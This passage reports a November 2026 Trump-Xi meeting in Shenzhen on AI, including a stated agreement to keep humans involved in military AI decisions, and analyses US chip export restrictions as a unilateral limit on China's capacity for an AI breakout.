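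Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua reported that Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that Trump told other leaders the same day that the United States opposed any global regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology. He and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

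Advanced chips remained in dispute, and Bessent said that the United States would restrict their sale to China. Such restrictions reduce the number of chips available for a Chinese breakout, and they require neither China's consent nor inspectors. They do not limit American capacity, so China has little reason to treat them as a first step towards a shared limit.
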